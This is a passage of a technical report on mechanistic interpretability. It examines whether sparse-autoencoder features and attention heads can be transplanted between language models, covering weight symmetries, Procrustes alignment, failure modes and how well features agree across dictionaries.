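# Sparse features as liftable modules: can learned components be moved between neural networks?

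## What it means to lift a component out of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a trained neural network by finding pieces inside it, working out what each one does, and tracing how they produce the output together. They give these pieces names, such as a "French feature" in one language model or an attention head that "copies names" in another. Each name describes what the piece does in the network where researchers found it.

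A stronger claim is that the component would do the same job in another network. Lifting is not an established term, but here it means taking a component out of one network (the donor) and putting it into another (the host), where it works as before, with any adjustment stated openly. The claim is close to what people usually mean by a module, though Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity. The properties they collected from different fields include specialization, reusability and replaceability. A named feature has at best been shown to be specialized, and lifting it tests whether it is also reusable and replaceable.

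Whether features carry over between networks affects how much work it takes to interpret each new model. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, imagined a "periodic table" of visual features that researchers could fill in once and consult for every model. If features differ from network to network, the field would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to reduce this work by building an expensive interpretability tool on a small language model and transferring it to a larger one. Lifting could also be useful in engineering. *Same-Size Capability Transfer Reveals a Performance–Localization Tradeoff in Deterministic Function Calling* examines whether a narrow skill can move from a trained donor into an untuned model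 without retraining the target. The same question applies to abstention, the ability to decline to answer when the needed information, tool or knowledge is missing. Lifting can also help check the labels that researchers give to features. If a "French feature" does nothing recognisable outside its home network, the label may have attributed to one component what an arrangement of many parts does.

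### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers each layer multiplies by. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each text, so copying an activation is very different from copying a weight.

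*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's embedding plus the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

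Two kinds of layer take turns. An attention layer consists of heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, one head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head copies, and $W_O$ determines where in the stream the head writes it. The attention weights $A_{ij}$, which the head computes from two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions it copies from. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It projects the stream onto a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back.

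A head depends on the layers before and after it, even though it looks like a natural candidate for lifting because the heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output. Every earlier layer contributes to the sum that the head reads, and the head's output has an effect only through the later layers that read it.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a sum, $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$, where each $W_{f}$ is a feature's direction and each $x_{f}$ is the strength of that feature. The small networks trained in the paper represented more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.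 The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Networks can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

Superposition is why single neurons make poor parts. One neuron in a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation $x$ with $N$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, $M$ being much larger than $N$, the standard form is

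$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder on the left turns the activation into $M$ feature strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Newer versions enforce sparsity differently. The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, zero out any strength below a learned threshold, and TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest. None of them rebuilds the activation perfectly. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, anyone who works only with features misses the leftover $x - \hat{x}$.

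An SAE feature has two parts. A row of the encoder detects it, and a column of the decoder, $d_i$, gives its direction in the stream. Both parts belong to the SAE, which researchers attach to the network from outside and which the network does not run as part of its own computation.

The French feature is a real example. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each SAE feature by its mean strength in one language minus its mean strength in the other nine. Because the translations share their meaning, they differ mostly in language. For most languages, one feature scored well above the rest. The labels can overlap, though. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature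 was also among the top two for Spanish.

### Four grades of the claim

"The French feature transfers" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much has to move.

Grade 1 is the claim that two networks represent the same feature, and testing it doesn't involve moving anything between them. For example, a researcher runs the same texts through both networks and finds a feature in each that responds to French. The usual evidence is a correlation between the two features' strengths across many tokens, but a correlation can mislead. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which are different features but would fire together on most photographs of dogs. Similarly, a French detector and a detector of Romance languages would look alike if French were the only Romance language in the test set.

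At grade 2, a tool that reads the feature in one network also works in the other. The tool might be an SAE or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a tool that identifies the language of a text by counting how often language-specific features occur. This tool lifts if it distinguishes French from other text when a researcher applies it to the host's activations. Success means that the host contains the information in a compatible form, though the host may not use it.

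Grade 3 requires an effect on the host's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the donor's French direction to the host's stream, $x' = x + \alpha d$, and the host, prompted in English, continues in French. A direction that does this is called a steering vector. An alternative is an activation patch, which copies a component's output from one run into another without changing any weights. Research on function vectors does this between prompts within one model, so donor and host are the same network. With either method, the effect has to be the intended one. When Deng and colleagues removed the top two French features from the stream, the model's predictions got much worse on French and changed far less on other languages. One would want to see similar selectivity in a host.

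Features that fire on the same inputs do not necessarily have the same effects. Bricken and colleagues compared an Arabic-script feature in two small transformers that differed only in their random starting point. The features' strengths had a correlation of 0.91, but their direct effects on the output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. The second figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because both features made Arabic tokens more likely, and most of the scatter came from small effects on tokens that hardly mattered. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that set off translation. They found 22 in Gemma 2 that recurred across four combinations of source, target and prompt language and, coincidentally, 22 in Gemma 3. Even when tested in their original model, only one feature from each set reliably improved translations when amplified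 and harmed them when suppressed.

A component's job may need to be divided into narrower functions. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppresses the model's production of French but leaves its comprehension intact. Lifting that feature into another network should therefore transfer a tendency to write French without giving the host knowledge of the language.

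Grade 4 is the full claim that the component's weights compute the same thing in the other network. Suppose a head in the donor finds French words earlier in a passage and passes a "French" signal to the current position. A weight transplant copies that head's four matrices into the host, where the head must find French words in the host's own activations and write a signal that the host's later layers can use. The transplanted head must detect the need for French in every new text, whereas in a grade 3 experiment the donor or the researcher has already determined that French is called for. The head must also work in unfamiliar coordinates, since rotating a residual stream along with every matrix that touches it leaves a network's behaviour unchanged.

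Chen and colleagues copy an SAE's weights into a new setting, but this is not grade 4, because the SAE was never part of the donor's computation. Meeting a higher grade also does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. For example, a vector could make a host produce French without matching any feature the host uses on its own, which would be grade 3 without grade 1.

### What counts as an adjustment

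Few components can be moved between networks unchanged. For example, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have residual streams of different widths, so a direction from one cannot be added to the other. Some translation is therefore necessary, but it is difficult to allow this without the translation itself producing the behavior credited to the component.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. Connecting the halves directly fails even when the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Fine-tuning everything above the join can fail to distinguish a trained lower half from a random one. They therefore froze both halves and trained only a simple linear layer between them. To check the method, they stitched in an untrained lower half. Accuracy dropped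 a lot, especially at later layers, so the linear layer was not doing the recognition by itself.

For language models, the counterpart is a fitted map, a function that translates one model's activations into the other's. The researcher runs both models on the same texts and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that $W x_{donor} + b$ is as close as possible to $x_{host}$. The map is affine if it includes the offset $b$ and linear if it doesn't. The strictest common version, a Procrustes rotation, allows only rotation and reflection.

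The map between networks needs to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps reached a perfect score on a grammatical task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task, so any competence the score reflected must have come from the map. Even simple maps should be treated with some caution. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy from convolutional stitches between layers far apart in two small image networks, but suspected that the stitches were finding different representations that merely gave similar results.

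The data and objective used to fit the map matter as much as its form. If a map is fitted on English and German text and then carries over a French direction that wasn't used to fit it, it has only translated between the two networks' representations. A map trained until the host produces French has itself learned to steer the host toward French, and the donor may have contributed little. Bansal and colleagues' stitching layer falls somewhere between these cases because they trained it on the classification task itself, which is why they needed the random control.

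Scaling the lifted component's strength by a single number, called a gain, is also a fair adjustment if the researcher chooses that number using examples not used in the final test. Updating the host's or the component's weights on the task is retraining. The result may be useful, but it no longer shows that the component worked without retraining.

A common way to score a lift is gap recovery, the host's gain divided by the original gap between donor and host. If the donor answers in French 90% of the time when it should, the host does so 50% of the time, and adding the lifted part raises the host to 70%, the part has recovered half the gap.

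### Early history

The first careful measurements came from image recognition. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. Copying the first two layers lost almost no accuracy, but copying more layers lowered it.

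A control experiment by Yosinski and colleagues explains much of the fall. They copied layers from the B network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again, so that the task never changed. Accuracy still dropped when they cut in the middle of the network, most of all after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another while training together, and the new upper layers could not recover the fit. They called these features fragile and co-adapted. Co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while at layers 6 and 7 the main cause was that the features had specialised in task A. When the copied layers were allowed to go on learning, the loss vanished and the transferred networks beat the ones trained directly on B by 1.6% on average, so fine-tuning hides a bad fit. Even the frozen copies were not true lifts by the standard above, because the new upper layers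 were trained around them. The losses are more telling because they occurred despite that training.

Later work deliberately kept the pre-trained parts fixed. *Beyond Fine Tuning* (Anderson, Shaffer and colleagues, 2016) froze whole networks and trained new modules alongside them. *Network Transplanting* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) came closer to grade 4. It connected the lower part of a network that recognised one category of object to the upper part of another network that had not been trained on that category. Both parts stayed frozen, and only a small adapter between them was trained. However, the adapter was trained to imitate the donor's upper layers, so it was fitted to the task as well as to the coordinates.

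In 2020, *Zoom In* proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, but they called their evidence anecdotal. From 2023 on, sparse autoencoders made the hypothesis easier to test in language models by giving researchers thousands of candidate features to compare at a time. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of features across models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

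## Why a component may not work outside its own network

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so two networks can give the same output for every input and yet have parts that can't be swapped. A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. Most of them interfere little with moving a component to another network, but the one that acts on the residual stream can stop the component from working there.

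### Different weights, same function

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where each row of $W_1$ holds one neuron's incoming weights and each column of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights. Shuffling the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ in the same way only changes the order in which the neurons' contributions are summed, so the output stays the same. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 such orderings, so neuron 7 in one network need not correspond to neuron 7 in another.

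A neuron's scale is arbitrary too. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger without changing the layer's output. Many current transformers use gated MLPs, which multiply the outputs of two branches together. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that one of these branches can be scaled by any non-zero factor, including a negative one, as long as the output matrix cancels it.

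Two attention heads can also compute the same function with different weights. Replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$, for any invertible $M$, leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. The query and key matrices can be changed in a similar way, though some methods of encoding word position restrict which changes are possible.

None of this matters much if the whole unit moves. An attention head copied with all four of its matrices keeps its internal coordinates, but copying $W_V$ without $W_O$ will produce nonsense.

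The residual stream is harder because every component shares it. Before each layer reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. The gains would break this equivalence because they stretch some coordinates more than others. But a weight matrix always follows the gains, so one can fold them into the matrix by multiplying each of its columns by the corresponding gain.

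With the gains folded in, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any rotation or reflection $Q$ of the stream leaves the output unchanged if the weights change to match:

$$W_{embed}' = Q W_{embed}, \quad W_{in}' = W_{in}Q^\top, \quad W_{out}' = Q W_{out}, \quad W_{head}' = W_{head}Q^\top$$

Here $W_{in}$ stands for every matrix that reads the stream, $W_{out}$ for every matrix that writes to it, and $W_{head}$ for the final matrix that produces the token scores. A token's stream starts as $Qx$ instead of $x$. The first layer reads it through $W_{in}Q^\top$, and since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the neurons and heads receive exactly their old inputs. They write $Q$ times their old output, so the stream after the layer is $Q$ times the old stream, and the same argument applies to each later layer. At the end, $W_{head}Q^\top$ removes the rotation,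 so the token scores are unchanged.

Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction whose entries are all equal differently from all others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual fix of absorbing the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

If the gains stay where they are, much less freedom remains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Coordinate 17 in one network might be minus coordinate 203 in another. Even these changes are enough to break a lift. Sweeney took a small trained weight update that made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify sentence sentiment with 94.5% accuracy, and moved it into a relabelled copy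 of the same model. It scored 94.4% with the correct reordering and signs, but with the correct reordering and no sign flips it scored 52.3%, no better than the model without the update.

That host was a transformed copy of the donor, so the experiment checks the algebra but doesn't show how separately trained networks are related. The symmetries don't show this either, because they only describe how two networks could differ while computing the same thing, and real pairs also compute somewhat different things. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from a common base kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in place. But for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, no relabelling of the whole stream predicted activations on new text.

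### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a donor's residual stream has two dimensions and stores a concept along the first axis. When the concept is present with strength 3, the activation is $x = (3, 0)$. A component that reads this activation with the vector $r = (1, 0)$ gets $r \cdot x = 3$.

If the host is the same network with its stream rotated by 90 degrees, the concept is just as strong, but the activation is $(0, 3)$. The host's own components have rotated with the stream and read along $(0, 1)$, so they still get 3. The transplanted component reads along $(1, 0)$ and gets 0. If the rotation is 120 degrees, the activation is about $(-1.5, 2.6)$ and the transplanted component gets $-1.5$. Because the sign is wrong, a component that was supposed to encourage French would discourage it.

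If we undo the rotation before the component reads, it receives $Q^\top(Qx) = (3, 0)$ and the reading is 3 again. Rotating the component's reading vector to $Qr$ has the same effect. Either way, we also have to rotate the component's output into the host's coordinates, or it will write in the wrong direction.

The wrong sign is mostly a problem in low dimensions. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, a random rotation would typically shrink the reading of 3 to about $3/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.06$, positive or negative. A raw transplant between unrelated coordinate systems should therefore usually appear to do nothing, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the component wouldn't be useful in the host.

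### Finding the rotation

In practice nobody knows $Q$, and one has to estimate it from examples. Run both networks on the same $N$ tokens and put the activations in the columns of two matrices, $X_D$ for the donor and $X_H$ for the host. The Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal $Q$ that brings $QX_D$ closest to $X_H$ in total squared error. Because $Q$ preserves lengths, the error expands to

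$$\|X_H - QX_D\|^2 = \|X_H\|^2 + \|X_D\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q X_D X_H^\top)$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. The task is therefore to make the trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X_H X_D^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$. Substituting gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q V \Sigma U^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top Q V\, \Sigma) = \sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}, \qquad Z = U^\top Q V$$

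$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, and that happens when

$$Q^\star = UV^\top$$

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) derives the same solution and adds a single scale factor, $\sum_i \sigma_i / \|X_D\|^2$ in this notation. The error left after fitting measures how far the two sets of activations are from being rotated copies of each other.

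The method needs activations from the same text, at corresponding token positions, in streams of equal width. The text has to be varied because one pair of activations doesn't determine the map. In the 120-degree example, a reflection fits the pair $(3,0)$ and $(-1.5, 2.6)$ as well as the rotation does, but the two maps send $(0,1)$ in opposite directions. A second pair along the other axis shows which map is correct. In a real model, the same problem affects any direction that the fitting text rarely activates, such as one for a language that hardly appears in it. If the widths differ, no rotation exists and one has to fit a general linear map. Han recommends keeping that map simple so that it only converts coordinates, in line with the proof by Sutter and colleagues.

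A close match between representations does not guarantee a working network. Han re-initialised some middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained the damaged copy to match the original's internal representations, using CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. The score reached about 0.99, yet perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. Training the copy to match the original's *outputs* brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, though its representations were no better aligned than before. Because CKA ignores rotation, it cannot detect whether activations lie in the directions the next layer uses.

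### Failures that no rotation repairs

Even a perfect translation of coordinates only puts the component's inputs and outputs in the right places. There may be nothing at those places. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe a piece of a weight matrix by the direction $v$ that it reads, a gate $g$ that switches it on or off, and the direction $u$ that it writes. For an activation $x$ it adds $e\,u$ to the output, where $e = g\,(v \cdot x)$. They score how strongly piece 1 feeds piece 2 as

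$$\mathbb{E}[\,g_2\, e_1\,]\;(u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

where the average runs over many tokens. The average is large if the two pieces are active together, and the dot product is large if piece 1 writes along the direction that piece 2 reads. A rotation can correct the dot product, but it can't add a piece that the host never learned.

Cao and colleagues applied this to a well-studied circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". One piece of an early attention head detects that a name has occurred twice, and a piece of another head responds to repeated patterns. Both feed a later head that steers the model away from the repeated name. If someone moved only that later head into a host network without the duplicate-name signal, the head would be intact but would lack the input it needs.

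A lifted component can also fail on the output side. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) points out that weights have no effect on an input if they read only directions in which the activation is zero, and that a ReLU neuron that stays off passes nothing on. The component could therefore compute the right answer but write it to directions that no later layer reads.

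Some directions have no effect even in the donor. In *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq imagine ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one combination of the ten. There is real activity along the other nine independent directions, and a sparse autoencoder or a similar method may well pick them out as features, but that activity affects nothing. Lifting one of these features into a host would fail because it had no function in the donor.

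A component can also fail because of a difference in scale. Many components act only when a reading passes a threshold, which training sets to suit the donor's activations. If the same concept produces weaker readings in the host, the component will stay off when it should act. The later case of abstention gives a numerical example. Rotation cannot fix this because it preserves length. RMSNorm helps only partly, because it cancels a difference in the size of the whole stream, but the concept may still make up a smaller share of the host's stream than of the donor's. A gain or a new threshold would be the right fix.

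The component may also be the wrong unit to move. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, training the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input. One of the model's attention heads looks like a textbook "previous token head", with about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. But the pieces responsible for this behaviour, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, span several heads in the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. The heads also seemed to collect mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this was weak.

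Moving the textbook previous-token head alone would transfer only part of the previous-token information. It would also transfer an unrelated function, because the same head helps track punctuation and other syntax boundaries. This is one small model, but it shows that a head can fail to be a self-contained module because it performs only part of one function and also contributes to another.

Interference from superposition is a further difficulty. Suppose the host reads one concept with $(1, 0)$ and another with $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding the vector $(3, 0)$ to strengthen the first concept gives a reading of 3 for it, but also an unintended reading of 1.8 for the second. With only two concepts, adding $(3, -2.25)$ instead gives readings of 3 and 0. This is why the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering with it, as a commenter on *activation space interpretability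 may be doomed* argued. But when a stream holds more features than dimensions, no vector can strengthen one feature without changing the reading of any other.

A donor and host may also arrange their features at different angles. A rotation preserves every angle, so if the French and Spanish directions are 80 degrees apart in the donor and 60 degrees apart in the host, no rotation can align both directions with their counterparts. Lifting neurons is also difficult because functions can share them. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function. The average neuron then serves twenty functions, so lifting the ten neurons behind one function also lifts fragments of many others.

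### Features that do not add up

So far, this report has treated a feature as something that could in principle be removed from an activation, leaving the other features in place. This assumes that the activation is a sum of features, as sparse autoencoders model it. Bushnaq has argued that this assumption, which people often make without noticing, is separate from the assumptions that each feature is a single number and can be read along a direction. Features could meet both of those conditions and still not sum to the activation.

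His counterexample is a model that represents a thousand animal features, few of them active at once, in a fifty-dimensional part of its activations. The fifty dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the "size" direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The model's computation therefore uses both the animal features and the attribute features as variables.

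For example, let furriness be $(1, 0)$, size be $(0, 1)$ and "bear" be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let the activation be $(0.6, 0.8)$. A bear circuit reads 1, a furriness circuit reads 0.6, and a size circuit reads 0.8. The bear feature alone accounts for the whole activation, and so do the two attributes together. Adding all three at these values gives $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice the activation. Halving every coefficient would give the right total, but then the dictionary would list "bear" at 0.5 when the circuit that uses it reads 1.

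One objection is that the attributes are the real features and the animals are only common combinations of them. In this scheme, a small pink elephant without a trunk would be indistinguishable from a rabbit with the same attributes, so the model may have no separate concept of an elephant. Bushnaq replies that some combinations are special because particular circuits take them as input. Describing an elephant-fact circuit in terms of fifty attributes would make a simple lookup seem complicated. I think this is partly a dispute over what "feature" means.

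The arithmetic holds however that question is settled. It is not yet known how often real models are built this way, though Bushnaq guesses that it is common.

If he is right, a feature can be real without being a separable part. Moving "bear" into a host network also moves size and furriness, because they are the same vector. A host with circuits for size but none for bears would then act as if something large were present, without any of the donor's facts about bears. Activations alone aren't enough to predict whether this will happen, because it depends on which directions later weights read.

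One response is to look for parts in the weights. The weights that read "bear" and those that read "size" can be separate pieces of one matrix, which sum to that matrix without counting anything twice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that weight components can pick out more directions than the activation space has dimensions. But these pieces still read and write in the donor network's coordinates, so all the earlier obstacles to moving them remain.

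### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens once a researcher has fitted a rotation on text unrelated to the skill.

| Cause of failure | Result after the fitted rotation | What should help further |
|---|---|---|
| Different coordinates only | Nearly full gap recovery | Nothing more needed |
| Missing upstream feature | Component stays inactive or responds to the wrong inputs | Patching in the missing signal |
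| No downstream reader | Component responds correctly, but behaviour doesn't change | Moving the later components too |
| Different activation scale | Component acts too rarely or too often | A gain or a new threshold |
| Skill spread over many parts | Small gain from any one part | Moving the parts together |
| Interference | Intended effect with side effects | A vector chosen to avoid the host's other readers |
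| Features that don't add up | Side effects on related attributes | Moving the weights that read the feature |

A lifted component can fail for several reasons at once, so the final score is seldom enough to tell them apart. Recording the component's activity in the host separates some of them. If the component never responds, the problem is in its input or threshold, and if it responds correctly but has no effect, the problem is downstream. A rotated copy of the donor is a useful control host, because a correct procedure must recover the full effect there.

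If components fail because the two networks use different coordinates, lifts between models fine-tuned from the same base should often work without a map, and a map should matter most between separate training runs. Han expects transplants to succeed more often where donor and host activations overlap at the insertion point, which later transplant experiments test directly. If a rotation fits well on unseen text and the component still fails, different coordinates can't fully explain the failure.

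## Do separately trained networks learn the same sparse features?

A French detector should be easiest to lift into a network that already has one. The grade 1 claim is that separately trained networks have the same features. Researchers usually test it by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network and looking for features that match. But an SAE is also a trained network with a random starting point, so a mismatch may mean that the networks differ, or that the SAEs divided up similar activations in different ways.

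### Measuring a match

The simplest way to compare two features is by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature can be matched to the feature in the other dictionary with the highest cosine, but then several features may share a match. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the two methods and found little difference in practice.

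Comparing directions only makes sense if both dictionaries use the same coordinates. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions typically has magnitude around $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$. The best of 4,096 unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.16. A low cosine between features from separately trained networks therefore doesn't show whether the networks learned the same features, though a high one would be surprising.

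Correlating the features' strengths across tokens avoids the problem, because rotating a network doesn't change when its features fire. But features that fire together can still be different, like the fur and dog detectors, or have effects that match poorly, like the Arabic-script features. Comparing networks that split text into different tokens also requires aligning those tokens.

One can also apply a whole SAE to the other network's activations and see how well it rebuilds them. The usual score is explained variance,

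$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. This is a grade 2 test, and it scores the dictionary as a whole, so a good result can hide many features that don't match.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose measured how much SAEs trained on the same network differ. They trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if encoder and decoder cosine similarity both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, and if both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000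 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer, often non-English words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

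The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. ReLU SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may partly explain why earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model actually uses.

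This makes comparisons between networks harder to interpret. If 40% of features match across two networks, two SAEs trained on the same network might match no better. A fair study would report both figures.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that a representation is a sum $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the $M$ columns of $A$ are feature directions and at most $K$ of the strengths in $z(x)$ are non-zero. They also assume that no combination of $2K$ or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that if the inputs combine features in enough different ways, a smaller dictionary can describe every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many features at once.

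In Bushnaq's example, the "bear" direction equals 0.6 times "furriness" plus 0.8 times "size", so the three directions can cancel exactly. The second assumption rules out a dictionary that contains all three, so the theory's results apply only if real networks don't represent features this way.

A real SAE usually has fewer features than the network and only approximates its activations. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Rank the atomic features by how often they are active, so that $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the frequencies after the $m$-th. A sufficiently well-trained SAE with $m$ features recovers feature $i$ whenever

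$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The proof also requires a suitable sparsity setting and texts in which no two features always appear together.

Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. With $C = 1$ for illustration, a dictionary of 10,000 features is guaranteed to contain the 100 most common ones, and a dictionary of 40,000 is guaranteed to contain the 200 most common. Quadrupling the dictionary size therefore doubles the number of guaranteed features but halves their share of the dictionary, from 1% to 0.5%. So the core of stable features could grow even though Paulo and Belrose saw overlap fall in larger dictionaries. The guarantee is loose, and the SAEs in Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered a much larger fraction.

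The theory makes three predictions. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. And a large enough SAE should contain both broad features and their narrower versions. The last prediction is the most surprising, because researchers have often seen broad features split in larger SAEs. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" may be replaced by separate features for words beginning with "ab" and "ap".

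Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on each model.

- About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. When matched by activations instead, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.
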